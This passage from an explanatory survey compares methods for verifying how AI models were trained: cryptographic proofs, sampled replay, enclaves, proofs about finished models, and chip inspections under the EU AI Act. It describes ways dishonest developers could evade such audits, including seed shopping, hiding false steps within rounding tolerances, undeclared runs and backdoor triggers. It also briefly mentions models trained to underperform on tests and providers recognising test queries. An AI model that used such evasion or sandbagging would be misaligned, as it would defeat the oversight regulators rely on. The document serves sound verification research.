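The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test results suggest. When the program replays a step, the certificate records the value of only one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a sketch has 21 numbers for a row of 2,048 weights, and the trainer changes 22 of those weights in a way the sketch misses. The random weight is one of those 22 about once in 92 million replays, and the program replays only one step in a hundred. Such a small change may be harmless, and in Liu and Sharma's tests on a model with 100 million weights, the sketch detected every change they designed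 to evade it. But those tests don't cover every possible attack.

The certificate is also only as reliable as the program that makes it. The proofs assume that a zkVM or something equally strong guarantees that this program runs correctly, but the fast version relies on obfuscation, which makes the code and its secret key hard to extract or alter. The trainer controls the machine and can study the program for as long as they like. In a small trial, an AI coding agent using Kimi K3 failed to forge a certificate in eight hours. Liu and Sharma don't present this as a professional security audit, and it is weak evidence of what a well-funded trainer could do in a year.

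To check the certificate, the auditor needs the initial state and the finished model, but not the training data or the weights in between. The certificate still reveals something about the data, because it includes hashes of short stretches of the training text that let others test whether a given document was in the data.

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) protect the checking program with hardware instead. Many server processors can run a program in an enclave, a part of the machine whose contents the owner can't read or change. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there. Training a language model entirely inside an enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a GPU. Ge and colleagues leave most of the work on an ordinary GPU and use the enclave to check it.

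They designed the system for differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. The trainer shortens each record's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the average. Because noise makes the model less accurate, a company might be tempted to leave it out. At each step, the following happens:

1. The GPU computes the shortened gradients and sends their average to the enclave.
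2. The enclave rejects the average if it exceeds the maximum length. It then draws a hidden random number and, with a probability of 10%, recomputes the gradient itself.
3. The enclave adds the noise and updates its own copy of the weights. The GPU receives the seed for the noise only now, so it can't adapt its gradient to the noise.

Training continues while the enclave runs its queued checks. On language tasks with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the whole procedure increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%.

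The enclave holds the weights and applies every update, so the trainer can't swap in another model between steps. A false gradient can move the model only as far as the length limit allows. The chance of detection is 10% for one false step and 99.5% for fifty.

The enclave and the GPU round differently, so this system also has to tolerate small differences. To stop a trainer from exploiting that tolerance step after step, the enclave adds up the small differences it finds in checked steps and aborts the run when the total gets too high. It also recomputes unusually large differences in 64-bit arithmetic and limits how many of them it accepts. For GPT-2, this keeps the total hidden deviation below the equivalent of about ten fully forged steps, with at least 95% probability.

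Ge and colleagues tried attacks that used 50 false steps to make the model more accurate. These improved accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points and leaked no measurable extra information about the training records. Under the researchers' theorem, however, a trainer who used the same number of false steps to expose one particular person could in the worst case weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

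The auditor also has to trust the processor's maker and assume that nobody has broken the enclave. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* notes that with GPUs that have built-in enclaves, an attacker who extracts the signing key from a single device can destroy the guarantee.

### Replay compared with circuit proofs

The difference in cost between re-running steps and proving them is largest for the biggest models. If a run of 100,000 steps costs $100 million, re-running 459 steps costs about $459,000. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 459 of the largest proofs would cost about $6.4 million and cover only a small part of each step. But an auditor who re-runs a full step needs a cluster that can hold the model, and the trainer has to hand over the model's state.

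Replay also adapts more easily to new kinds of training. The auditor runs the trainer's own program, including its attention layers, optimizer and floating-point arithmetic, so nobody has to design a circuit for each new operation.

| Method | Who sees the weights and data | What the auditor relies on | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit proof of every step | only the trainer | cryptography | exact equality, usually in fixed-point arithmetic |
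| Full replay with rounding logs | trainer, auditor and, in a dispute, the judge | at least one honest auditor | identical hashes |
| Sampled replay by a committee | trainer and committee | honest majority, honest calibration, deposits | gradient differences within measured limits |
| Obfuscated checking program | the trainer; the auditor sees only the initial and final weights, and others can test for known texts | a program the trainer can't break | identical results on the same hardware |
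| Enclave with an ordinary GPU | the trainer; the auditor sees the finished model but not the data | the processor's maker and an intact enclave | small differences within a total budget |

With exact matching, a silent GPU error counts against whichever party had it, even if both were honest. Allowing a tolerance lets some of these errors pass, but a trainer can try to hide false results within it.

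Anyone can also check a proof years later without the model or the data. But people have to trust the auditor to accept the result of a replay, and a second auditor can repeat the replay only if the trainer has kept the saved states, the data and a working copy of the software.

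## Can the finished model be checked instead of its training?

Circuit proofs and replay both check the steps that led to a model. An auditor could instead ask for a proof about the finished weights alone, so the work of proving would no longer depend on the length of the training run. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, partly to save work. Their more urgent reason is that a valid proof of training can still mislead the auditor, because the trainer may have tried many random seeds and kept the one with the most convenient result.

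### Choosing a convenient seed

The seed determines every random choice in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the records. A proof of training shows that the committed data and seed lead to the committed model, but not how many other seeds the trainer tried first. Suppose a lender wants its model to reject one particular applicant. It could train the model a thousand times with different seeds, find a run in which the applicant scores just below the approval threshold, and produce a valid proof of that run alone.

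Tan and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reference model, then 1,000 more models with the same settings but different seeds. They measured the share of test records that at least one of the 1,000 models classified differently from the reference model. That share was between 1.5% and 13.5% for confident predictions, depending on the dataset, and between 43% and 49% for the rest.

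"Confident" is used loosely here, for any predicted probability below 0.45 or above 0.55. The 13.5% is a total over all 1,000 models, and the trainer must choose one. The attack is therefore more useful to a trainer who cares about a few particular records than to one who wants to shift predictions for thousands.

The seed's large effect is also odd for logistic regression, where every seed should lead to the same best model if training goes on long enough. In another of the paper's tests, 1,000 models trained on one of these datasets for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) all ended within 0.00001 of the optimum. Models that close together give practically identical predictions. The paper gives the same number of epochs for the attack, so some other setting must have left those models much further from the optimum.

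The seed matters more in neural networks, since training from scratch with different seeds can produce quite different solutions, but each attempt requires a full training run. A thousand attempts at a one-second logistic regression take 17 minutes. Nobody will repeat a $100 million run a thousand times, although a trainer could try many seeds for a short fine-tuning stage at the end.

### Taking the choice of seed away from the trainer

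The auditor can supply the seed, as Garg and colleagues suggest. The auditor then has to be involved before training starts and count the seeds it issues. Otherwise a trainer who dislikes a result can report a crash and ask for another seed. Customers who check the proof later also have to trust that the auditor and the trainer didn't pick the seed together.

A public source of randomness removes the need for that trust. Zhao and colleagues propose hashing the latest block of a blockchain together with the trainer's identity. Nobody can predict the result before the block appears, and anyone can recompute it afterwards. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* points out that public randomness also stops a trainer from using the order of the records to plant hidden behaviour. But if a new block appears every ten minutes, a trainer can collect a thousand seeds in a week, and twice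 as many with a second identity. To prevent this, the trainer would have to announce each run before its block appears, and somebody would have to count the announcements.

The third option is to derive the seed from the dataset, for example from its Merkle root. This needs no outside party, but it protects least against a trainer who tries many seeds. The trainer can get a new root by changing one unimportant record or the random string in a commitment. In the version by Choi and colleagues, the trainer also adds a freely chosen 32-bit number so that honest developers can run several experiments. This allows 4.3 billion seeds per dataset. Their scheme addresses a different attack, in which the trainer starts from finished weights and constructs data that would lead to them. Any change to the data changes the initial weights and the order of the records, so the constructed data no longer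 work.

### Measuring the distance to the best model

For some kinds of model, the data and the loss function determine a single best set of weights. In Tan and colleagues' method, the trainer proves that the committed model lies within a small distance ε of this optimum, a property they call "optimum vicinity". The seed and the number of training steps therefore don't matter.

Proving this doesn't require knowing the optimum, because the gradient bounds how far away it can be. The loss has to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips, as it is in logistic regression. Training usually adds a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)·‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ is the regularisation strength. With this penalty, the slope at any point is at least λ times the distance from the bottom of the bowl.

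To derive the bound, let w* be the optimum, ℓ the loss on the data, and L the full loss including the penalty. Convexity means that

(∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w*)) · (w − w*) ≥ 0

The gradient of the penalty is λw, which adds exactly λ‖w − w*‖² to the left side. At the optimum the full gradient is zero, so

∇L(w) · (w − w*) ≥ λ‖w − w*‖²

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The left side is therefore at most ‖∇L(w)‖·‖w − w*‖, and dividing by λ‖w − w*‖ gives

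‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

For the earlier record with x = 2 and y = 10, a model with a single weight w has the loss ½(2w − 10)². With λ = 1, the penalty is ½w² and the full gradient is 2(2w − 10) + w = 5w − 20. The optimum is w = 4, compared with 5 without the penalty. A trainer who stops at 3.9 has a gradient of −0.5, so the bound puts the model within 0.5 of the optimum. The true distance is 0.1. The bound is five times too large because it uses only the penalty's curvature and ignores the curvature the data add. A trainer who stops at 3 has a gradient of −5 and can prove only that the model is within 5 of the optimum.

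A small distance from the optimum also limits how far any prediction can move. In logistic regression, the predicted probability changes by at most 0.25·‖x‖·ε, because the function that turns scores into probabilities never has a slope above 0.25. For a record of length 8 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.02. Tan and colleagues drew 1,000 random models from within each distance of the optimum and counted the changed predictions as before. The table covers only confident predictions.

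| Dataset | 1,000 seeds | Within 0.1 of the optimum | Within 0.05 | Within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.7% | 0.95% | 0% | 0% |
| Bank | 3.3% | 0.76% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Chess1 | 13.5% | 2.5% | 0.34% | 0% |
| Chess2 | 13.4% | 3.1% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Heart | 1.5% | 0.43% | 0.01% | 0% |

A dishonest trainer would choose the direction of the change deliberately instead of at random, but the formula covers that case too. At ε = 0.01, it limits the change in the model's output to less than 0.05 for most test records. Predictions near the threshold can still flip: the random models changed 10% to 16% of the unconfident predictions at ε = 0.01 and at least 89% at ε = 0.1, about twice as many as changing the seed did. The proof is therefore useful only if the proven distance is small.

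The trainer also keeps some influence over where the optimum lies, because the optimum depends on the dataset and on λ. The auditor should therefore insist on fixing λ before seeing any results. In the paper's tests, the trainer tries four values of λ and keeps the one that gives the most accurate model.

### Keeping rounding errors on the safe side

The circuit calculates the gradient in fixed-point numbers, and rounding could make the bound too small. With two decimal places, 1.23 × 4.57 = 5.6211 is rounded to 5.62, so a trainer could appear to prove that the value is at most 5.62 when it is actually higher.

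Interval arithmetic prevents this by storing a lower and an upper limit for every value. The product becomes the interval 5.62 to 5.63. Multiplying it by 3 gives 16.86 to 16.89, which contains the true result of 16.8633. At the end, the circuit uses only the upper limit. Multiplying two intervals takes more work than multiplying two numbers, because the circuit must multiply each end of one by each end of the other, round every product both down and up, and pick the smallest and largest results. For the function that turns scores into probabilities, Tan and colleagues use two chains of straight lines, one always below the true curve and one always above it.

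Most of the distance that the trainer proves comes from this caution. The proven distances for logistic regression were between 0.0073 and 0.0084, and in a test on the Adult dataset the approximations alone added 0.0066 to 0.0082. Shorter line segments would reduce this added distance with little extra computation.

The circuit needs only one gradient over the whole dataset, however long the training took. The Boolean circuit (built from operations on single bits) was about 246 times smaller than one proving all 1,000 epochs. For an arithmetic circuit, the estimated reduction is 3.7 to 4.6 times, presumably because finding the smallest and largest product requires comparisons, which are inefficient in such circuits. For support vector machines, another simple classifier, the largest reductions were 370 times for Boolean circuits and 16 times for arithmetic ones.

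These ratios assume a training run of 1,000 epochs. The Boolean circuit is about as large as one that proves four epochs of ordinary training, and the arithmetic circuit is as large as one that proves 220 to 270 epochs. If the run had fewer epochs than that, proving the training itself would take a smaller circuit.

The proofs used Boolean circuits and took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours. Tan and colleagues estimate that the protocol by Garg and colleagues would need about 145 hours for 1,000 epochs on a dataset similar in size to the largest one used in these proofs, although the two protocols use different proof systems. A drawback is the amount of data sent, which reached 203 GB from one party for Chess2, a dataset of about 20 million numbers.

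### Why the bound fails for deep networks

In a deep network, a zero gradient doesn't mean that the model is anywhere near the best one. Two weights in a row are enough to show this. Let the network multiply its input by a and then by b, and train it on one record with input 1 and label 1. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the loss is

½(ab − 1)² + 0.05(a² + b²)

If a and b are both 0, the gradient is exactly zero, so the bound gives a distance to the optimum of 0. But this network outputs 0 for every input, and its loss is 0.5. The best solutions are a = b = 0.95 and a = b = −0.95, where the output is about 0.9 and the loss is 0.095. Flipping both signs leaves the output unchanged, so there is no single optimum to measure the distance to.

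Stronger regularisation doesn't make the method work. When λ is 1 or more, the false optimum disappears, but only because the penalty is so strong that setting both weights to 0 really is the best solution. Larger networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. Tan and colleagues accept that their method can't cover the neural networks in Kaizen, the system that chains proofs of single training steps.

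This check can still cover the last layer of a network. Garg and colleagues point out that developers often take a large existing model, leave it unchanged, and train a logistic regression on its outputs. Training that regression is a convex problem, so the check applies to it. The auditor would also need to know that the outputs came from the large model, which its provider could confirm with a digital signature.

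### Testing a language model after it is committed

For a whole language model, the trainer can instead prove how well the finished model does on a test. Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT for this purpose:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results are acceptable. The trainer fixes the circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
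4. The trainer runs the committed model on them, reports the result and proves that it is correct.

The trainer has to commit to the model before learning the test texts. Otherwise the trainer could train the model on them and get an excellent result that is little evidence of how it performs on other texts. The auditor also needs new texts for every audit, because the trainer has already seen the old ones.

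The usual measure is the loss on predicting the next token. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, the total loss is −ln(0.5 · 0.25 · 0.8) = 2.3, or 0.77 per token. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could test a claim of such training by requiring a loss below, say, 1.1. The same circuit can compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests.

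The circuit contains only a forward pass and the measurement, and the trainer proves both with sumchecks and lookup arguments. The table gives the results for one text of 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Model | Commit to the weights | Prove the covered operators | Check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
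| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the covered operators takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or roughly half an hour for this model, but the trainer does this only once per model.

Liang and colleagues calculated these times by measuring each operator (such as matrix products, softmax and normalisation) separately and adding up the results according to how often each model uses it, rather than by timing complete proofs. The inputs were tensors of the right size filled with artificial numbers, not the models' real weights and activations. Some of the times for non-linear functions were estimated from measurements at other sizes. The commitment times cover only the weights, although the trainer also has to commit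 to the intermediate results in every audit. The sums are a reasonable estimate of the main work, but a complete proof could take longer.

One text of 512 tokens is also a very small test. If the time grows in proportion to the number of texts, 1,000 texts would take about 14 hours for the smaller models and 36 hours for a model with 13 billion weights. That is still far less than Kaizen would need to prove the training of a much smaller network, but zkLLMPoT and Kaizen prove different claims.

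### What a proof about the outcome leaves open

A proof of the loss doesn't show which data the trainer used. A model trained on licensed books and one trained on pirated copies could reach the same loss, and both trainers could prove it. The auditor can check for a particular text by measuring the model's loss on it, since an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But the loss may also be low because the text is formulaic or widely quoted, and a normal loss doesn't prove that the text was absent.

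Optimum vicinity ties the model to a committed dataset only approximately. If the loss is an average over a million records of length 4 or less, and λ is 0.01, adding one undisclosed record moves the optimum by less than 0.001. A proven distance of 0.01 therefore can't rule out such a record, but a proof of every training step would.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system meant to let users verify that the language model behind an answer was trained on datasets certified by the authorities that own them, without the computation needed to verify the whole training process. Because the system doesn't prove that whole process, it presumably can't rule out that the model was also trained on undeclared data.

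An auditor also can't tell from a model's loss how much computing went into training it. The same weights could come from a month of training or a year, and a company that copied another company's model could prove the same loss without having trained anything. A proof of training from random initial weights at least shows the auditor that the declared steps took place.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest problem for any test. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one text in a million, a test on 1,000 texts has a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if the test includes the trigger, the auditor might not notice, because zkLLMPoT reveals only the combined result. One text with a loss of 10 per token instead of 1 raises the average over 1,000 equally long texts by only 0.009. The trainer can also still try many seeds and keep a model with a convenient behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

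A proof of training doesn't exclude backdoors either, since the committed dataset may contain poisoned records. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* lists this as a limitation of ZkAudit. But ZkAudit lets the auditor query the data as well as the weights, for instance to check whether any record contains a suspicious phrase. Choi and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows what a model was trained on can aim tests much better than one who sees only its outputs. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer never commits to a training dataset, so the auditor can't query the data.

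## What could a regulator learn from a proof about a frontier training run?

Rules for the most advanced ("frontier") models could depend on how much computing went into a model, which data the developer used or left out, whether any training took place outside the declared run, and whether the released model is the one the run produced. The methods described so far vary widely in how well they support claims on these points, and some require far too much computation to use at this scale.

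### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers have two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

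The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and access to a model, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In practice, it starts with technical discussions and uses these powers only when discussion isn't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update.

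The provider supplies the count of operations. For a dense model it is easy to estimate, because each of the three matrix products in a layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight and token, which makes six operations in total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens and is nearly four times the threshold.

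A provider who wants to avoid the rule would underreport its computing, so the regulator needs an upper limit on the amount used. A proof of every training step, from random initial weights to the released model, gives that limit for the model's own training. It doesn't cover failed experiments or the computing that another model used to write the training text.

### Shavit's snapshots, transcripts and inspections

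Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, judged cryptographic proofs unworkable for large training runs because of their overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit's reason, that such methods can't efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". Shavit proposed monitoring the chips instead:

1. **Snapshots.** At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the trainer's storage, and records a hash. If the trainer knew the moment beforehand, they could swap in other weights just before it.
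2. **Transcripts.** The trainer keeps a record of each run with its settings, its data in order, and weights saved along the way. For every hash that an inspector finds, the trainer has to produce the transcript that leads to those weights. A "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, re-runs parts of it. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data.
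3. **A chip directory.** An international body tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, and inspectors examine a random sample. This looked feasible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the required class.

The number of inspections follows from the same formula as the number of sampled steps. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly trains on 314 of them for a year, which at full speed is about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having at least one after 30 days. A random inspection then finds evidence with a probability of 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%. The inspectors need 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. (A snapshot from before the run passes the legal limit isn't evidence of a violation, so this guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.)

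Shavit estimated that ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The hardest unsolved part is checking the transcripts. A cheating trainer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than on the training. For instance, they could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit proposes preventing this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, but leaves a provably secure check to later research.

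The scheme also depends on chips that their owners can't secretly tamper with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the hardware security of leading companies.

### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

Baker and colleagues also estimated that zero-knowledge proofs take about 500,000 times as much computing as the original computation. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly economic output.

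The estimate is a rough calculation for inference, given in a footnote. The proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one inference by a language model with 13 billion weights, which Baker and colleagues counted as one token. Ordinary inference on the same GPU produced 668 tokens per second, so by this count, proving a token took about 536,000 times as long as generating it (803 × 668). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues later cited this figure as an overhead for training.

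Counting one token per proof makes sense for a service that generates text one token at a time, with a new proof for each. But in training the text already exists, and a single pass covers all of it. According to Xia and colleagues, the 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. The same comparison then gives an overhead of about 260.

But 260 underestimates the overhead for training, because a GPU processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. A forward pass takes two operations per weight per token, so this model needs 5.3 × 10¹³ operations for 2,048 tokens. An A100 at half its peak speed does that in about a third of a second, so the proof took roughly 2,400 times as long. That is proportionally closer than 260 to the measured overhead for a LoRA fine-tuning step, about 1,000.

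| Basis of the estimate | Overhead | Cost of proving a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, one token per proof | 500,000 | $50 trillion |
| The same proof, counted as a pass over 2,048 tokens | 2,400 | $240 billion |
| LoRA fine-tuning step | 1,000 | $100 billion |

The lower figures are based on the assumption that the overhead stays the same for full training of a much larger model, which nobody has shown. Even so, the published figure is probably too high by a factor of a few hundred, but proving every step is still infeasible.

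### What newer results change

Even for text generation, a single proof can now cover a whole sequence instead of one token. Xia and colleagues list two recent systems that do this, DeepProve and zkAgent, so far for small models such as GPT-2.

They also list a much faster system from the company Attestable. It handles 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. Without proofs, the same GPU at 40% of its peak speed could process more than 6,000 tokens of existing text per second, so the overhead is about 120-fold. If training were as easy to prove as inference, the $100 million run would cost $12 billion to prove.

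Training is still harder to prove, despite recent results. For models with billions of weights, existing training proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning in fixed-point arithmetic.

The sampled design from June 2026 is affordable only because the trainer proves a tiny fraction of the run. Its estimated overhead is 2% to 10% plus the cost of the proofs, but it doesn't make proving cheaper per operation. One of its largest proofs would cost $14,000 and cover 2,048 tokens. If training on 15.6 trillion tokens costs $100 million, training on those 2,048 costs about 1.3 cents. The proof therefore costs about a million times as much as the training it covers, even though it checks only some entries of each matrix product.

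Baker and colleagues also objected that existing proofs reveal the model's architecture. Most systems still do. In Liang and colleagues' proof of a test result, for example, the architecture is a public input. If somebody built the June 2026 design, it would keep the architecture private.

### Which method supports which claim

The table assumes that the initial weights are public or come from randomness the trainer can't influence. For sampled methods, it also assumes that the trainer committed to every state before the sample was drawn. "Replay" means re-running all the training steps or a random sample of them.

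| Claim | Proof of every step | Sampled proof | Replay | Proof about the finished model | What the auditor has to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declared run took a certain amount of computing | Yes | Roughly; a few oversized steps can escape | Whole run: yes. Sample: roughly | No | Model size, number of steps and tokens per step |
| The trainer used only the committed data | Yes | Large additions show up, small ones usually don't | Whole run: yes. Sample: as for a sampled proof | No, for language models | A commitment to the data; for replay, the data |
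| Certain material was not in the data | With a second proof about the dataset | As above, with a second proof | As above, with a search of the data | No | A list of the material or a test for it |
| No extra training took place during the run | Yes | A single false step usually escapes | Whole run: yes. Sample: as for a sampled proof | No | Commitments to the first and last states; for a sample, to every state |
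| The released model is the committed one | With a further check | With a further check | With a further check | With a further check | The released weights, or proofs of the model's answers |

The last claim always needs a further check because a trainer can prove one model's history and release another. If the weights are public, anyone can compare them with the commitment once the trainer reveals the random string used to make it. A compressed version of the model wouldn't match, so the trainer would have to prove separately that it came from the committed weights. If customers can only send questions to the model, the auditor can collect some answers and demand a proof of inference for each. The auditor should pose as an ordinary customer, because Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognise a test from its wording or network address.

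A proof about the finished model could still help a provider contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk, because the dispute is about the model's capabilities. The provider could prove that the committed model scores below some level on dangerous tasks. The regulator would still have to consider that a provider can train a model to do badly on a test it could otherwise pass.

How much secrecy the method must preserve depends on who is checking. The Commission can demand access to a model, so it could run its own tests or ask for a replay. Rival countries can't make such demands of each other and would need either zero-knowledge proofs or something like Shavit's trusted cluster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that many published schemes for proving training aren't zero-knowledge, because they assume the verifier can see the inputs and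 the model.

### Runs that nobody declared

All four methods start from a run or a model that the trainer has declared. A company could prove every step of a harmless run while training a second model on other machines, and the proof would still be valid.

Baker and colleagues propose finding hidden runs through "compute accounting", which compares what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, were busy for 100 days, or a million chip-days. The company proves that it did a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the best achievable efficiency is 50% of peak speed, that run needs 463,000 chip-days. The other 537,000 would be enough for a second run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU threshold.

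An honest but inefficient developer can look like one hiding a training run. If its chips reached only 30% of peak speed, the declared run would take 772,000 chip-days. The regulator would count 309,000 of them as unexplained, enough for a hidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the range by comparing the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. They also suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency.

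This accounting covers only data centres that the regulator knows about. To find others, inspectors could track chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed, and use satellite images and intelligence. Employees are another source of information, because a large project is hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. They expect employees to become a less useful source as AI does more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a project.

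### Training after the committed model

A developer can also prove an honest training run and then keep training the model. Fine-tuning may take so little computing that it falls within the margin of error of compute accounting, and the methods Baker and colleagues describe are for activities that use thousands of chips for months.

The model in use provides better evidence. The developer could commit to each new version and prove that its training started from the previous one. The auditor would keep checking that customers' answers come from the latest committed version. These checks can't cover copies of a model whose weights are public or stolen, because anyone who has the weights can train them further.

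For current frontier models, the training after pre-training can be a large part of the whole. The June 2026 design covers only pre-training, so the proof would not cover the reinforcement learning that follows. Shavit's idea of committing to the data before training has a similar gap, because some of the data don't exist at that point.

### Harmful content in honestly committed data

A commitment only fixes the data, so a developer could commit to a dataset containing instructions for attacks, or biological sequences disguised as ordinary text, and then prove that it trained on that dataset correctly.

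Baker and colleagues describe several checks on the data that could run on a trusted cluster, so that the auditor doesn't see the records. A program could compare word frequencies with those typical of the declared kind of text, or measure how well an existing model predicts the data. An AI system could read the records and look for suspicious ones. The developer could also trace a random sample of records to their sources, although this might miss harmful material that someone planted in a public source before the developer collected it.

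Sampling works poorly when only a small part of the data is harmful. If 250 of a billion records are harmful, a random sample of a million has a 78% chance of containing none of them. The auditor would need a program that examines every record, and that program would detect only the kinds of material it was built to recognise.
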